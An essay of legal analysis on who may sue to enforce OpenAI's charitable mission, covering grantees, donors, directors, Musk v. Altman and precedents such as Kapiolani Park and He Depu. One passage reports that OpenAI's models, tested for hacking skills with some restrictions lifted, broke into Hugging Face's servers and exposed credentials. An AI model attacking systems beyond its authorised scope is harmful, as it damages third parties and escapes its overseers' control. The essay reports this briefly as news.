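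The Foundation's grantees are better placed to sue. If the Foundation had promised a medical charity three years of funding and stopped paying after one, the Iowa decision suggests that the charity could sue for the rest. Even before a payment was missed, the charity might try to stop the sale of control by arguing that it would leave the Foundation unable to pay. This is probably the best argument any of the seven has, but it depends on the facts. A sale at a high price would leave the Foundation with more cash for grants, and the charity could then object only to the change in control, which affects it no more than anyone else.

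An organization that only hopes for a grant, or once had one, has a much weaker claim to sue. The New York school in the Arizona case lost even though the Lincoln Foundation had once listed it as a beneficiary. New York Appellate Digest's *A Party Which Is Merely a Possible Beneficiary of a Charitable Trust* (2015) summarizes a similar case, in which a historical society sued a foundation. The founder's will did not mention the society, so the society did not belong to a "sharply defined" class and could not sue.

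An engineer who has just left OpenAI may know more about its conduct than some directors, and Traynor let trustees sue in *Holt* partly because people inside a charity learn of a breach before the attorney general does. Former employees may also own shares in the Group. But section 5142 lists officers and directors, not employees, and OpenAI's charter, unlike the Knapp Foundation's, does not name its staff as beneficiaries. Gordon Rees' *Charitable Trusts, Standing and the Special Interest Doctrine*, a post about Colorado law, describes an appeal in which former officers and directors tried to challenge a sale and lost because they could not show that it would tangibly affect them. A former OpenAI employee with shares could show an effect, but only as an investor, who might well profit if the Foundation gave up control. A former employee therefore probably cannot sue, and would do better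 to take what they know to the attorney general.

Of the seven, only open-source developers can point to words in the charter that seem to describe them. The 2015 certificate committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing a model means releasing it so that others can run and modify it, and most of the people who do are developers. In April 2020 OpenAI replaced the phrase with a promise to seek to "distribute" its technology. A developer could argue that the older wording still binds money OpenAI received before the change, citing *Knapp*, where amending the charter was not enough to change the purpose. OpenAI took in about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, much of it under the older wording.

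That might be a good argument about what OpenAI owes, but it is a weaker argument that developers can enforce it. Even the old certificate referred to "the public benefit", not the benefit of developers, and the words "when applicable" left OpenAI considerable discretion. Developers are also an easy group to join, much like the followers of Henry George. A developer's suit would also have to be about releasing technology, whereas the sale in this example is about control. A developer would probably lose, although a judge who balanced several factors might find this a closer case than the subscriber's.

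Courts have mostly been unmoved by the arguments an AI safety group could make for being allowed to sue. The group could say that it understands the subject, will still exist in ten years, and wants nothing for itself. It could also say that hardly anyone else is both willing and able to bring the suit, which bears on social desirability, one of the five factors Blasko and her co-authors listed. Devotion to Henry George's ideas did not help the groups that sued the Lincoln Foundation. In 1964 Minnesota's Supreme Court turned away a national foundation that wanted to take part in a case about another charity's purposes. The judges allowed that the foundation might have a better chance than an ordinary member of the public of receiving the money, but held that it had no greater claim to it.

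The safety group might instead ask to file a brief as a friend of the court, which does not require standing, but the judge can refuse. Before the Melbourne church's case reached New Hampshire's highest court, the trial judge refused its request to file one and told it to share its information with the state official who supervised charities. A safety group would probably get the same advice.

The displaced worker has the most painful complaint, but she would almost certainly lose. An illustrator who has lost most of her clients to image generators can say that a charity for the benefit of all humanity has made her life worse, and that her loss is nothing like the public's general interest in good AI policy. But the charter does not promise that nobody will be worse off, and OpenAI would answer that a technology can benefit humanity even if some people lose work because of it. Under the test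 in *Veterans' Industries*, she must also gain or lose by the direct effect of the judgment, and an order that keeps the Foundation in control of the Group would not bring her clients back. She resembles the Delaware landowners, who were affected by the trust's plans but were not the people it existed to serve.

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that AI developers share, has the clearest injury. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face's servers in early July 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills without some of the usual restrictions, and the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log and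 recommended that users replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face has a better case than almost anyone for saying that OpenAI failed to benefit it. It could also argue that it is not a meddlesome outsider, because it did not go looking for a dispute. It could probably sue for its losses from the attack, as it could sue any company whose software had broken into its servers. But it probably could not sue to enforce the mission. To stop the sale of control, it would have to connect the attack to the Foundation's duty to its purpose. It might argue that a business without a charity above it would test dangerous models less carefully, so the sale would expose Hugging Face to another attack. However, many other companies run servers that an AI model could attack, and the Foundation already controlled the Group when this attack took place.

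### Grievances that everyone shares

All these plaintiffs would face a further barrier in federal court. Article III requires a personal injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Federal judges therefore refuse to hear generalized grievances, which are complaints that a plaintiff shares with everyone and that amount to a wish to see the law obeyed. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a 1992 case about endangered species abroad, the US Supreme Court explained that a person has no case if the remedy would help them no more directly than it would help the public. A person who sues OpenAI purely as a member of humanity is asking for almost exactly that kind of remedy.

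An injury can support a lawsuit even when many people share it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that they said a lobbying group had to disclose by law. Nearly every other voter lacked the same information, but the Court held that going without it was a concrete harm. If an OpenAI model emptied a billion bank accounts, each account holder would have an injury of their own. Someone who complains only that the Foundation has abandoned its mission does not have one yet. They could argue that the change makes a future disaster more likely, but federal courts generally require a threatened injury to be imminent, or the risk of it to be substantial. A plaintiff would have trouble showing that a change in who appoints a company's directors creates such a risk for them personally.

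A plaintiff who brings a charitable-trust claim in federal court has to pass two separate tests, Article III and the special-interest rule. Hugging Face would satisfy Article III in a suit over the attack, but that would not give it a special interest in the Foundation's purpose. Someone suing simply as a human being would fail both tests. *Musk v. Altman* offers little guidance on how Article III applies to beneficiaries, because OpenAI's objection there concerned how Musk had routed his donations.

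State courts can be more generous than federal courts about who may sue, though some apply similar rules. Gordon Rees notes that Colorado generally requires a distinct injury, as federal courts do, and New Hampshire's judges usually ask whether the plaintiff has suffered the kind of legal injury the law was meant to prevent. In Delaware and Massachusetts, a beneficiary would also have to overcome the attorney general's exclusive role.

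Congress cannot give people a right to sue in federal court if they have suffered no concrete harm. The Supreme Court applied that limit in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), where a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. They sued under an act of Congress, but the Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue because the bureau had not sent their reports to any business.

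A state legislature has more freedom to let people sue, because Article III does not limit state courts. Until 2004, California's unfair competition law let anyone sue a business on behalf of the general public, even if the business had not harmed them. Voters ended the practice that year after complaints that some lawyers were using it to extract settlements from small firms. California's Legislature could still give a charity's beneficiaries a similar right.

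## When have courts let members of a wide public sue?

A few courts have let people sue on behalf of a very wide public even though no statute authorized it. The clearest example concerns a city park in Honolulu held in trust, with the public as the only beneficiary.

In 1896 the Republic of Hawaii, a landowner named William Irwin and a park association combined their land to create Kapiolani Park. The law and deeds that put the park in trust barred the trustees from leasing or selling any of it. The city of Honolulu later became the trustee. In the 1980s it proposed to give a company called Pentagram a plot beside the zoo for 15 years, and Pentagram agreed to spend at least $1.5 million building a restaurant there. The city called the deal a "concession", meaning permission to use the land rather than a lease.

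The Kapiolani Park Preservation Society, a nonprofit whose members included some of the park's neighbors, sued to stop the deal. Hawaii's attorney general had written a long opinion expressing serious doubts about the restaurant, but then supported the city in court.

In *Kapiolani Park Pres. Soc. v. Honolulu* (1988), the Supreme Court of Hawaii let the Kapiolani Park Preservation Society sue. Justice Padgett wrote that the attorney general had "abandoned the defense of the possible rights" of the public. The city filed no regular accounts with a court, and it had refused to ask a judge whether it had the power to make the disputed deal. If nobody else could sue, the city could dispose of the whole park with the attorney general's agreement, and residents could not challenge it. The court therefore held that "members of the public, as beneficiaries of the trust, have standing". It also ruled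 that the deal was a lease and that the city had no power to grant it.

Padgett mentioned that some of the society's members lived near the park, but he did not rely on that fact. He also did not ask how many people used the park or whether they might all sue. The decision is therefore about as good a precedent as anyone could hope for if they wanted to sue OpenAI simply as a member of humanity.

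It is a narrow one, though. Justice Nakamura agreed with the result only on the understanding that three conditions had to be met:

- the trustee is a government agency that files no regular accounts and will not ask a court for instructions, even though its power to act is in real dispute;
- the attorney general has actively supported the alleged breach;
- citizens would have no remedy if the court refused to hear them.

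The OpenAI Foundation is not a government agency, so it would not meet the first condition if a court applied that condition strictly. There was also a particular reason to distrust the attorney general in Honolulu, whose office was representing the state as a defendant after a state board had approved the restaurant. A California judge could still adopt Padgett's broader reasoning, that the public must have some way to sue when its official defender has changed sides. The judge would then have to decide whether that had happened with OpenAI.

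### Did the attorneys general side with OpenAI?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and then chose not to object to it. A critic could say this put them on OpenAI's side. If a member of the public sued to undo the restructuring, they might well defend the terms they had accepted, much as Hawaii's attorney general defended the restaurant. Padgett also thought that when the law was open to reasonable doubt, the city's lawyer and the attorney general "should have brought the matter to the courts". California's attorney general instead dealt with the doubts about OpenAI by agreement.

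Even so, the two attorneys general look more like officials doing their job. The attorneys general's national association, NAAG (2021), lists responses ranging from an informal meeting through negotiation and mediation to a full trial, and leaves the choice to the attorney general. An official who negotiates conditions has done something to enforce the charity's purpose, even if a tougher official would have obtained more. If every such agreement gave the public a right to sue, a charity would have much less reason to offer concessions, because it could not be sure of ending the dispute.

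The two charities' documents also differ. The deeds to Kapiolani Park prohibited leases, so the attorney general was supporting something the founders had expressly ruled out. OpenAI's stated purpose does not specify how its nonprofit must control the business. Judging whether a particular structure will benefit humanity is largely prediction, and an honest official might get it wrong without abandoning the public.

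The comparison with Honolulu would be much closer if OpenAI broke one of the conditions and an attorney general defended the breach in court. If the attorney general knew about the breach and did nothing, the case for letting the public sue would be weaker, because the Supreme Court of Hawaii relied on the state attorney general's active support for the city.

### If officials stay silent

One can reasonably argue that an attorney general's inaction should be enough to let members of the public sue. According to a draft Restatement excerpted in The ALI Adviser, the attorney general's role grew out of defending "subjects that could not defend themselves", including charities. If the attorney general has the power to sue because the public can't, an attorney general who never uses it leaves the public with no protection.

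Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, proposed a way around this problem in 80,000 Hours' *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded in March 2025. A federal judge had just refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, but had offered Elon Musk an early trial on his charity claim. Musk's standing was in doubt. Chan Loui suggested that if the attorneys general did not act, the judge could name a "special interest party" to argue for the public. She had in mind something like a foundation that works on the safe development of AI. She listed four conditions:

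- the attorney general is not using their authority, for example because the office lacks money or staff;
- nobody else would protect the charity's assets;
- the alleged misconduct is serious;
- the remedy sought is a suitable way to enforce the charity's purpose.

The attorney general decides who becomes a relator, but under this proposal the judge would decide. Chan Loui thought OpenAI's situation could meet the conditions. She also said that courts rarely use this option and that an attorney general might object to it. In her view, a judge who thought the attorney general was holding back for political reasons could overrule the objection.

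Her conditions resemble the five factors that Blasko and her co-authors found in the cases, except that she leaves out the nature of the class of beneficiaries. That omission would most help a charity for all of humanity, since its class is the main obstacle to a private suit. It is also her proposal's largest departure from what courts have done. Judges in Arizona and New Hampshire still weighed the class when an attorney general had been inactive, and the plaintiffs in the Yale case that CALI reprints also lost.

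Musk's case was also in federal court, where a safety foundation would need Article III standing to bring its own claim. It might avoid that requirement by joining the case only to support the relief Musk had already requested, but its place in the case would then depend on Musk's standing, the weakness it was supposed to fix.

An attorney general's silence is also hard to interpret from outside. The office may be short of lawyers, it may be negotiating in private, or it may have investigated and found no breach. Only the first explanation fits Chan Loui's argument well. When she spoke, California had already asked OpenAI for documents, and she did not know how far the inquiry had gone. She also said the attorneys general might negotiate conditions for a restructuring, which is roughly what they did. Her proposal was for a case in which officials never acted, so it gives little support to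 someone who thinks they acted but settled for too little.

### England's "person interested"

English law lets more people ask to sue a charity, but they must get permission first. Section 115 of the Charities Act 2011 allows claims by any "person interested" in a charity and by inhabitants of the area a local charity serves. Jing (2021), in *Enforcing charitable trusts*, explains that Parliament first enacted a version of this rule in 1853 and has never clearly defined it. In *Re Hampton Fuel Allotment Charity* (1989), the judges thought charities varied so much that looking for a definition was "to search for a will-o'-the-wisp". According to Law Journals' *Rosenzweig v NMC Recordings Ltd*, a claimant should have "some good reason" for going to court and an interest "materially greater than or different" from that of ordinary members of the public. The claimant in that case qualified;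 he had accused a man of sabotaging his career and dominating a charity's selection group. A person suing OpenAI purely as a member of humanity would fail even this test, because their interest is the same as everyone else's. Hugging Face would have a better chance under the English test than under the American rule, since OpenAI's models attacked its servers.

A claimant who qualifies as a "person interested" must still get permission from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, or from a High Court judge if the commission refuses. In *Scott v National Trust*, hunters and tenant farmers sought judicial review, the usual way to challenge a public body in England, after a large conservation charity banned deer hunting on its land. The claimants included the masters of two hunts that had used 17,000 acres of that land, Estates Gazette's *R v National Trust for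 Places of Historic Interest or Natural Beauty* reports. The court refused because they should have brought charity proceedings with permission, according to Maitland Chambers' *Scott v The National Trust*. Requiring permission can also screen out claimants who are really suing for themselves. In *Susan Hoggarth & Ors v Rev Neil Bowler & Ors* (2025), six people tried to stop a small charity from selling a caravan park, and the trustees alleged that the real aim was to help one claimant's company buy it. An American state could adopt a similar system without allowing a large number of lawsuits. Critics of OpenAI would still have to ask an official first, but they could go to a judge if the official refused.

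### Chinese dissidents and the Yahoo fund

American courts have been more willing to let people sue when a charity's documents single out a group within a wider purpose. In 2007 Yahoo settled a lawsuit by two imprisoned Chinese dissidents and the wife of one of them. They alleged that Yahoo had given the men's email account information to the Chinese government, which used it to prosecute them. Yahoo paid their families and gave $17.3 million "in trust" to a nonprofit, the Laogai Research Foundation. The fund was partly for legal and humanitarian help, "primarily" to people from China who had been imprisoned for expressing their views. The money could also be used to settle claims against Yahoo and to pay for the foundation's running costs and its human rights education in the United States.

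Seven other Chinese citizens sued in 2017. They said China had imprisoned them too for what they wrote online, and that Yahoo and the others in charge of the fund had drained it and ended the aid program. Six of the seven had received money from the fund. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly on the ground that the plaintiffs had no special interest.

In *He Depu v. Yahoo! Inc* (2020), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. Judge Garland had to apply District of Columbia law, and he drew two requirements from *Hooker*. Plaintiffs must challenge an "extraordinary measure" that threatens the trust's existence, and they must belong to a class that is sharply defined and limited in number. Yahoo did not dispute that ending the program was an extraordinary measure.

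Yahoo argued that the class was not limited because the fund could help online dissidents anywhere. Garland responded by citing *Knapp*, where the foundation could also spend money on people other than the employees. The word "primarily" gave Chinese dissidents priority, as the Knapp charter had done for the employees. He also relied on allegations that Yahoo had publicly described the fund as being for people imprisoned over what they wrote online, and had drafted guidelines that gave Chinese dissidents the "highest priority". The plaintiffs used a US congressional database of political prisoners to estimate the class at 800 to 1,200 people, which Garland thought small enough for the case to continue.

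Yahoo also pointed to a clause in the settlement that denied outsiders any rights. Garland held that such a clause may stop outsiders from suing for breach of contract, but that a trustee's duties do not come from contract.

The decision is limited because Garland was ruling at an early stage and had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He also did not need to decide whether the plaintiffs met Article III, because everyone agreed that they did. When the case returned to the trial court as *Depu et al v. Oath Holdings, Inc. et al* (2021), the judge dismissed part of it and let the rest proceed.

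*He Depu* is still little help to someone who wants to enforce OpenAI's mission as a whole. OpenAI's charter contains no word like "primarily", and its public statements of the mission refer to all of humanity, so a plaintiff would have to invent the smaller group of beneficiaries.

*He Depu* would be more useful if the OpenAI Foundation created a separate fund. If it put $100 million in trust primarily for patients with a rare disease and later shut the fund down, those patients would have a good argument under the decision. They could use that case to try to save the fund, but not to challenge the Foundation's control of the business.

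### The Unification Church's money

A dispute within the Unification Church shows that private parties can sometimes sue a charity that serves a worldwide movement. The Reverend Sun Myung Moon founded the church in South Korea in 1954. UCI, a nonprofit in the District of Columbia, supported the church's work around the world and received hundreds of millions of dollars from its Japanese branch. Moon's son Preston became UCI's president in 2006. Under him, the board removed two directors, deleted references to the Unification Church from UCI's stated purposes, and stopped funding an organization that UCI had supported for decades.

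Five plaintiffs sued: the two directors, the organization that had lost its funding, the Japanese church, and the Family Federation, which directs the movement worldwide. In *Family Federation for World Peace and Unification International v. Hyun Jin Moon* (2015), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals held that all five could proceed. Judge Steadman admitted that "special interest" was "a term of uncertain scope". The main question, he wrote, was whether letting a particular plaintiff sue would cause the problems the traditional rule was meant to prevent. He added that the growth of charities made it reasonable to relax a rule that left enforcement to "a busy Attorney General".

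The size of the movement did not count against these plaintiffs, but none of them was an ordinary believer. Each had held office in UCI, led the movement, donated a great deal to UCI or depended on its funding. A member of a local congregation who had given a few dollars would have had a much weaker case. For OpenAI, the nearest equivalents would be a removed director, a major donor and an organization that had relied on the Foundation's grants for many years, and only that organization would be suing as a beneficiary.

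The plaintiffs lost their special interest before the case ended. In 2022 the same court threw out their main claims, which concerned UCI's new purposes and its transfer of about $500 million in assets to another foundation. To decide whether these changes betrayed UCI's mission, a judge would have had to say what the church's beliefs required, which the First Amendment does not allow. That left the claims about three deals that had allegedly enriched Preston Moon: a $5.9 million property purchase, a $2 million loan and a consulting contract worth $120,000 a month.

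In *Family Federation for World Peace and Unification International v. Hyun Jin Moon* (2025), Judge Deahl called these deals "picayune" for a charity that controlled billions of dollars. The deals did not threaten UCI's existence, so the plaintiffs were no longer challenging an extraordinary measure and could not continue their suit. Deahl also explained that judges created the special-interest rule and that it does not come from Article III. Judges in the District could therefore loosen it without legislation, though he showed no wish to do so.

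The religious obstacle would not arise for OpenAI, since a judge may decide what a secular charity's purpose requires. But Deahl's comparison with UCI's total wealth would matter a great deal, because under his test an insider can take more from a richer charity before a beneficiary has standing to object. A grantee that could challenge the sale of the Foundation's control over the Group probably could not challenge an overpriced contract with a director's own company, even one worth tens of millions of dollars.

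## Can founders, donors and directors sue instead?

A director's right to sue a charity comes from her seat on the board, and a donor's right, if he has one, comes from his gift. Neither right depends directly on whether the charity serves a few people or all of humanity. Directors and donors are also more likely than beneficiaries to know what the charity promised and to have the money for a lawsuit.

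In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk sued OpenAI both as a former insider and as a donor. The judge dismissed his claims as an insider early on, but his claim as a donor reached a jury.

### Directors, officers and members

Section 5142 lets a charity's directors and officers sue over a breach of charitable trust, as *Holt* had already allowed trustees to do. If the OpenAI Foundation's board voted to sell its control of the business, a single dissenting director could sue without having to show that the sale harmed her.

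In California, a director must be in office when she sues, but she can continue the case if she later loses her seat. In *Turner v. Victoria*, a director of a California foundation sued her colleagues and lost her seat while the case was pending. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that she could continue. Under the opposite rule, a board could end a lawsuit by voting out the director who brought it. OpenAI cited *Turner* against Musk to argue that past directors have no standing, which is correct for someone who, like him, left before suing. A director who resigns in protest before suing therefore gives up her right to sue over the matter she is protesting.

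Musk's claims as a former member failed because of the same problem. Some nonprofits have members, who get a formal say in how the organization is run, such as a vote on who joins the board. Members can bring a derivative suit, in which an insider sues in the organization's name and any money recovered goes to the organization. Musk was a member of OpenAI's nonprofit from its founding until he resigned in February 2018. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI employee who joined his lawsuit in November 2024, had been a member from March 2019 to March 2023. They alleged on OpenAI's behalf that there had been self-dealing, which roughly means a charity doing business in which its directors have a financial stake.

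Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), without considering whether any self-dealing had taken place. Section 5233, California's self-dealing statute, limits who can sue to the attorney general and, if the attorney general is joined in the case, the charity, a member, a director, an officer or a relator. Musk and Zilis were neither directors nor officers, and the attorney general had not made them relators. The judge held that having been members "at one point" was not enough.

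Two months later, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed Musk and Zilis's remaining claims on OpenAI's behalf for the same reason. In those claims, they accused two OpenAI founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of breaching their duties to the nonprofit, and Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit companies of helping.

People with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in a charity's assets can sue under section 5142 but not under section 5233. A donor with such an interest could sue if the charity abandoned its purpose, but could not use section 5233 to challenge a deal that enriched one of its directors.

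### Musk's gifts

Donors traditionally had no better claim to sue than beneficiaries did. The American Law Institute's 1959 Restatement said that a settlor could not enforce a charitable trust merely because they had created it. The 2012 edition reversed this and allowed settlors to sue. One of its comments adds that a settlor has a special interest in the trust's purpose. On this newer view, a donor who counts as a settlor does not need to belong to a small class or show any personal loss.

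Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and spent $12.7 million on rent for OpenAI's offices. He said he gave on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, and he later asked the judge to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company during the case.

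Musk had no contract or gift agreement to present, so he relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman had told him of plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." By September 2017 the founders were discussing other structures. Musk told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI produced evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit business.

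In her March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether these exchanges had created a charitable trust a "toss-up". She therefore denied Musk a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, which judges normally grant only to a plaintiff who is likely to win. She thought that if there was a trust, an order protecting it would benefit the public. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does "significant and irreparable harm". She was less persuaded by the harm to Musk, who had offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers weeks earlier.

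The judge offered Musk an early trial on the claim. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, took the order to mean "that there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

The judge addressed Musk's standing briefly, in footnote 11. She wrote that because Musk had left OpenAI years before, his standing had to come from an interest in its assets. She noted the difference between the two Restatements and found his standing sufficient "as a settlor given the modern trend in that direction". She limited the finding to the motion before her, so OpenAI could raise the point again.

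The judge's May 2025 order let the charitable trust claim proceed, along with claims of fraud and implied contract. In the same order, she refused to let a group of former OpenAI employees file a friend-of-the-court brief. She said their draft contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. Former employees probably cannot sue over the mission themselves.

### Does California let donors sue?

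In October 2025 OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject Musk's claims without a trial. It argued that California had never adopted the newer Restatement's rule on settlors. It said a donor there could sue only if the donor had kept a right to get the gift back, and Musk had told the court that he had kept no such right.

Both sides relied on a 2005 California Court of Appeal decision, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. A donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, to support basic science research. If UCLA did not meet the conditions, the money was to go to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco, or to another medical school in the state. UCLA took the money but did not appoint anyone qualified. When the donor sued, UCLA argued that only the attorney general could. The court held that the attorney general's power did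 not "in this type of case" prevent a donor from enforcing the trust it had created.

OpenAI said that "this type of case" in *L.B. Research* meant one in which the donor had kept a reversionary interest, or a right to get the gift back, and it cited two federal trial judges who had read the decision that way. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money in *L.B. Research* would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor, and concluded that a donor can have standing without a right of return. She also quoted Traynor's remark in *Holt* that donors who direct their gifts to "certain charitable purposes" have an interest in them.

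Gonzalez Rogers was right about where the money would have gone, but the donor in *L.B. Research* still had a much stronger case than Musk. That donor had a written agreement that named the field, set conditions and specified what should happen if UCLA failed to meet them, while Musk had a collection of emails. A later judge could accept everything Gonzalez Rogers wrote about reversions and still think that *L.B. Research* protects only donors who put their terms in writing.

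In January 2026 she held that Musk had standing both as a settlor and through a special interest in enforcing the trust. The two grounds overlap, because the special interest came partly from his being the settlor. She also relied on the right he had kept to advise on his gifts, and on some evidence for his claim that he had attached conditions to them.

In a footnote, the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that section 5142 covers only charities incorporated in California. She saw no reason to apply Delaware law instead, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its headquarters there, and had allegedly broken its duties there. If other judges follow this part of the ruling, it could matter to many people besides donors. For example, a dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation could use California's statute without having to argue about *Wier*, the Delaware decision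 that gave the attorney general exclusive power.

Her explanation of why Musk himself qualified under section 5142 is less convincing. She cited his special interest and his "arguable quasi-contractual interest". But the section does not mention special interests, and a quasi-contract is not a contract. It is a duty a court imposes to make someone give up an unfair gain when no contract exists. Three months earlier, Musk had dropped his claim that a contract existed.

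### Money that passed through other hands

OpenAI also argued that, legally, Musk had not given it any money. Before OpenAI had its own tax exemption, he donated to YC.org, a nonprofit acting as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project and passes the money on. Musk later gave through donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to one of these funds takes a tax deduction immediately and can recommend later which charities should receive the money. Until then, the organization running the fund owns the money, and it has no legal duty to follow the recommendation.

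OpenAI relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Philip Pinkert had put money in a donor-advised fund and sued over its fees, saying they were excessive and reduced the amount he could direct to charity. The court held that he lacked Article III standing because he had never had a right to advise on the money that went to fees. OpenAI took this to mean that a donor who gives up control of his money in exchange for a tax deduction can no longer sue over it. It added that no court had ever let such a donor sue the charity that eventually received the money.

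Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI had read *Pinkert* too broadly. Pinkert complained about a fund's own fees, which he had no right to influence. Musk was suing the charity that received his money, and he relied on an advisory right that he held and had used. The trial judge in *Pinkert* had also distinguished the case from *L.B. Research* because Pinkert had put no restriction on his gift.

These differences are real, but they don't fully answer another of OpenAI's points, that if Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org owned the money when it went to OpenAI, then perhaps they were the settlors, not Musk. OpenAI conceded at the hearing that Musk's gifts to the donor-advised funds were unconditional and irrevocable, as tax law requires. It is a little hard to see how a gift that was unconditional when it left Musk could carry his conditions when it reached OpenAI, unless OpenAI agreed to them separately.

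The judge gave largely practical reasons in reply. Nobody had identified a case where an intermediary failed to send the money where Musk wanted. If donors lost standing by using an intermediary, she wrote, it would "significantly reduce" the enforcement of a large number of charitable trusts. Suing would be left to companies such as Fidelity, which have little reason to sue a charity over what happened to a customer's donation. Her answer makes good sense as policy, but an appeals court would probably want to know more about who created the trust, and when.

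### A gift that matches the mission

OpenAI's other main argument made the breadth of its mission relevant again. Under comment a to section 28 of the newer Restatement, a gift to a charitable institution for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates a charitable trust, while a gift for the institution's general purposes is charitable but does not create a trust in the Restatement's sense. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were for its general purposes, so there was no trust for him to enforce. It said the only restrictions his lawyers could identify were the same commitments that appeared in its own charter and public documents.

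A charity's declared purpose binds all of its assets, including general gifts, but under the comment the donor of a general gift cannot sue to enforce that purpose. This is sensible because every gift to a charity comes with the understanding that the charity will pursue its mission. If that understanding made each donor a settlor, anyone who had ever given the charity money could sue over how it carried out the mission.

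This rule would apply to Margaret Edes's home for widows as much as to OpenAI, because it depends on whether the gift's purpose is narrower than the charter's. But a mission for all of humanity makes the problem worse for donors, because people often give to such a charity out of belief in the mission as a whole, which the comment would stop them from enforcing. The instructions for a charity's federal tax return similarly define a donor's restriction as one more specific than the "broad limits" that follow from the purposes in the charity's governing documents. OpenAI reported no restricted gifts in its tax filings, and it said that Musk had access to those filings and did not object.

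Gonzalez Rogers rejected the idea that a donor must attach extra conditions when a gift "already aligns with the mission", and found no case law for it. She reasoned that a gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust even though research is a large part of what a research hospital does. In her view, the same was true of a gift to a nonprofit, open-source organization on condition that it stay nonprofit and open-source.

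The hospital example only partly supports the judge's reasoning. A research hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a donor who names research has picked out part of its work. Musk would have done something similar by asking OpenAI to publish its technology, though the 2015 certificate already committed OpenAI to seek to do so "when applicable". Asking it to remain a nonprofit is different, because that limits how it is organized, not which of its activities the money supports. Neither condition is the same as the mission. If a donor had written only that the money was "to benefit all of humanity", the gift would look very much like one for OpenAI's general purposes under comment a, and her reasoning about Musk's two conditions would not obviously change that.

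Even if a donor gets past comment a, the lawsuit has to be about something narrower than the mission. Musk could ask the court whether OpenAI had broken a promise to stay nonprofit and open source, but he did not ask it to decide whether OpenAI's models were good for humanity, and probably no donor could.

Whether Musk had attached his two conditions was a disputed question of fact, so Gonzalez Rogers left it for trial. She had not become much more confident in his case since calling it a toss-up. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must usually show that he will probably win, but to avoid losing before trial he needs only enough evidence to put the other side's version in genuine dispute.

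The evidence was mixed on whether Musk's gifts depended on OpenAI staying a nonprofit. In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, learned of OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about them. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. This was an outsider's impression, but Scott had no reason to help Musk. But Musk had also suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which would be a strange proposal from a donor who had given on that condition.

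### Too late

The trial began in Oakland in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk had started with 26 claims, but by trial the case against OpenAI focused on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). He wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman to be removed from the board (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

After deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously on May 18 that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, leaving the decision to the judge, who immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They did not decide whether a trust existed, whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, or whether OpenAI had broken them.

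A statute of limitations limits how long a plaintiff has to sue. In California, that time may not start running until the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to, so much of the argument was about what Musk knew and when. The American Bazaar gives a cutoff date for each of the three counts, and the dates appear to be counted back from Musk's filings. He sued on August 5, 2024, and had three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, which gives August 5, 2021 and August 5, 2022. The third cutoff, November 14, 2021, is three years before he added Microsoft as a defendant.

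The January order sets out much of the evidence on timing. Altman sent Musk proposed terms for a for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, but Musk did not reply to either. After the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. When Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". These events all happened before the earliest cutoff date.

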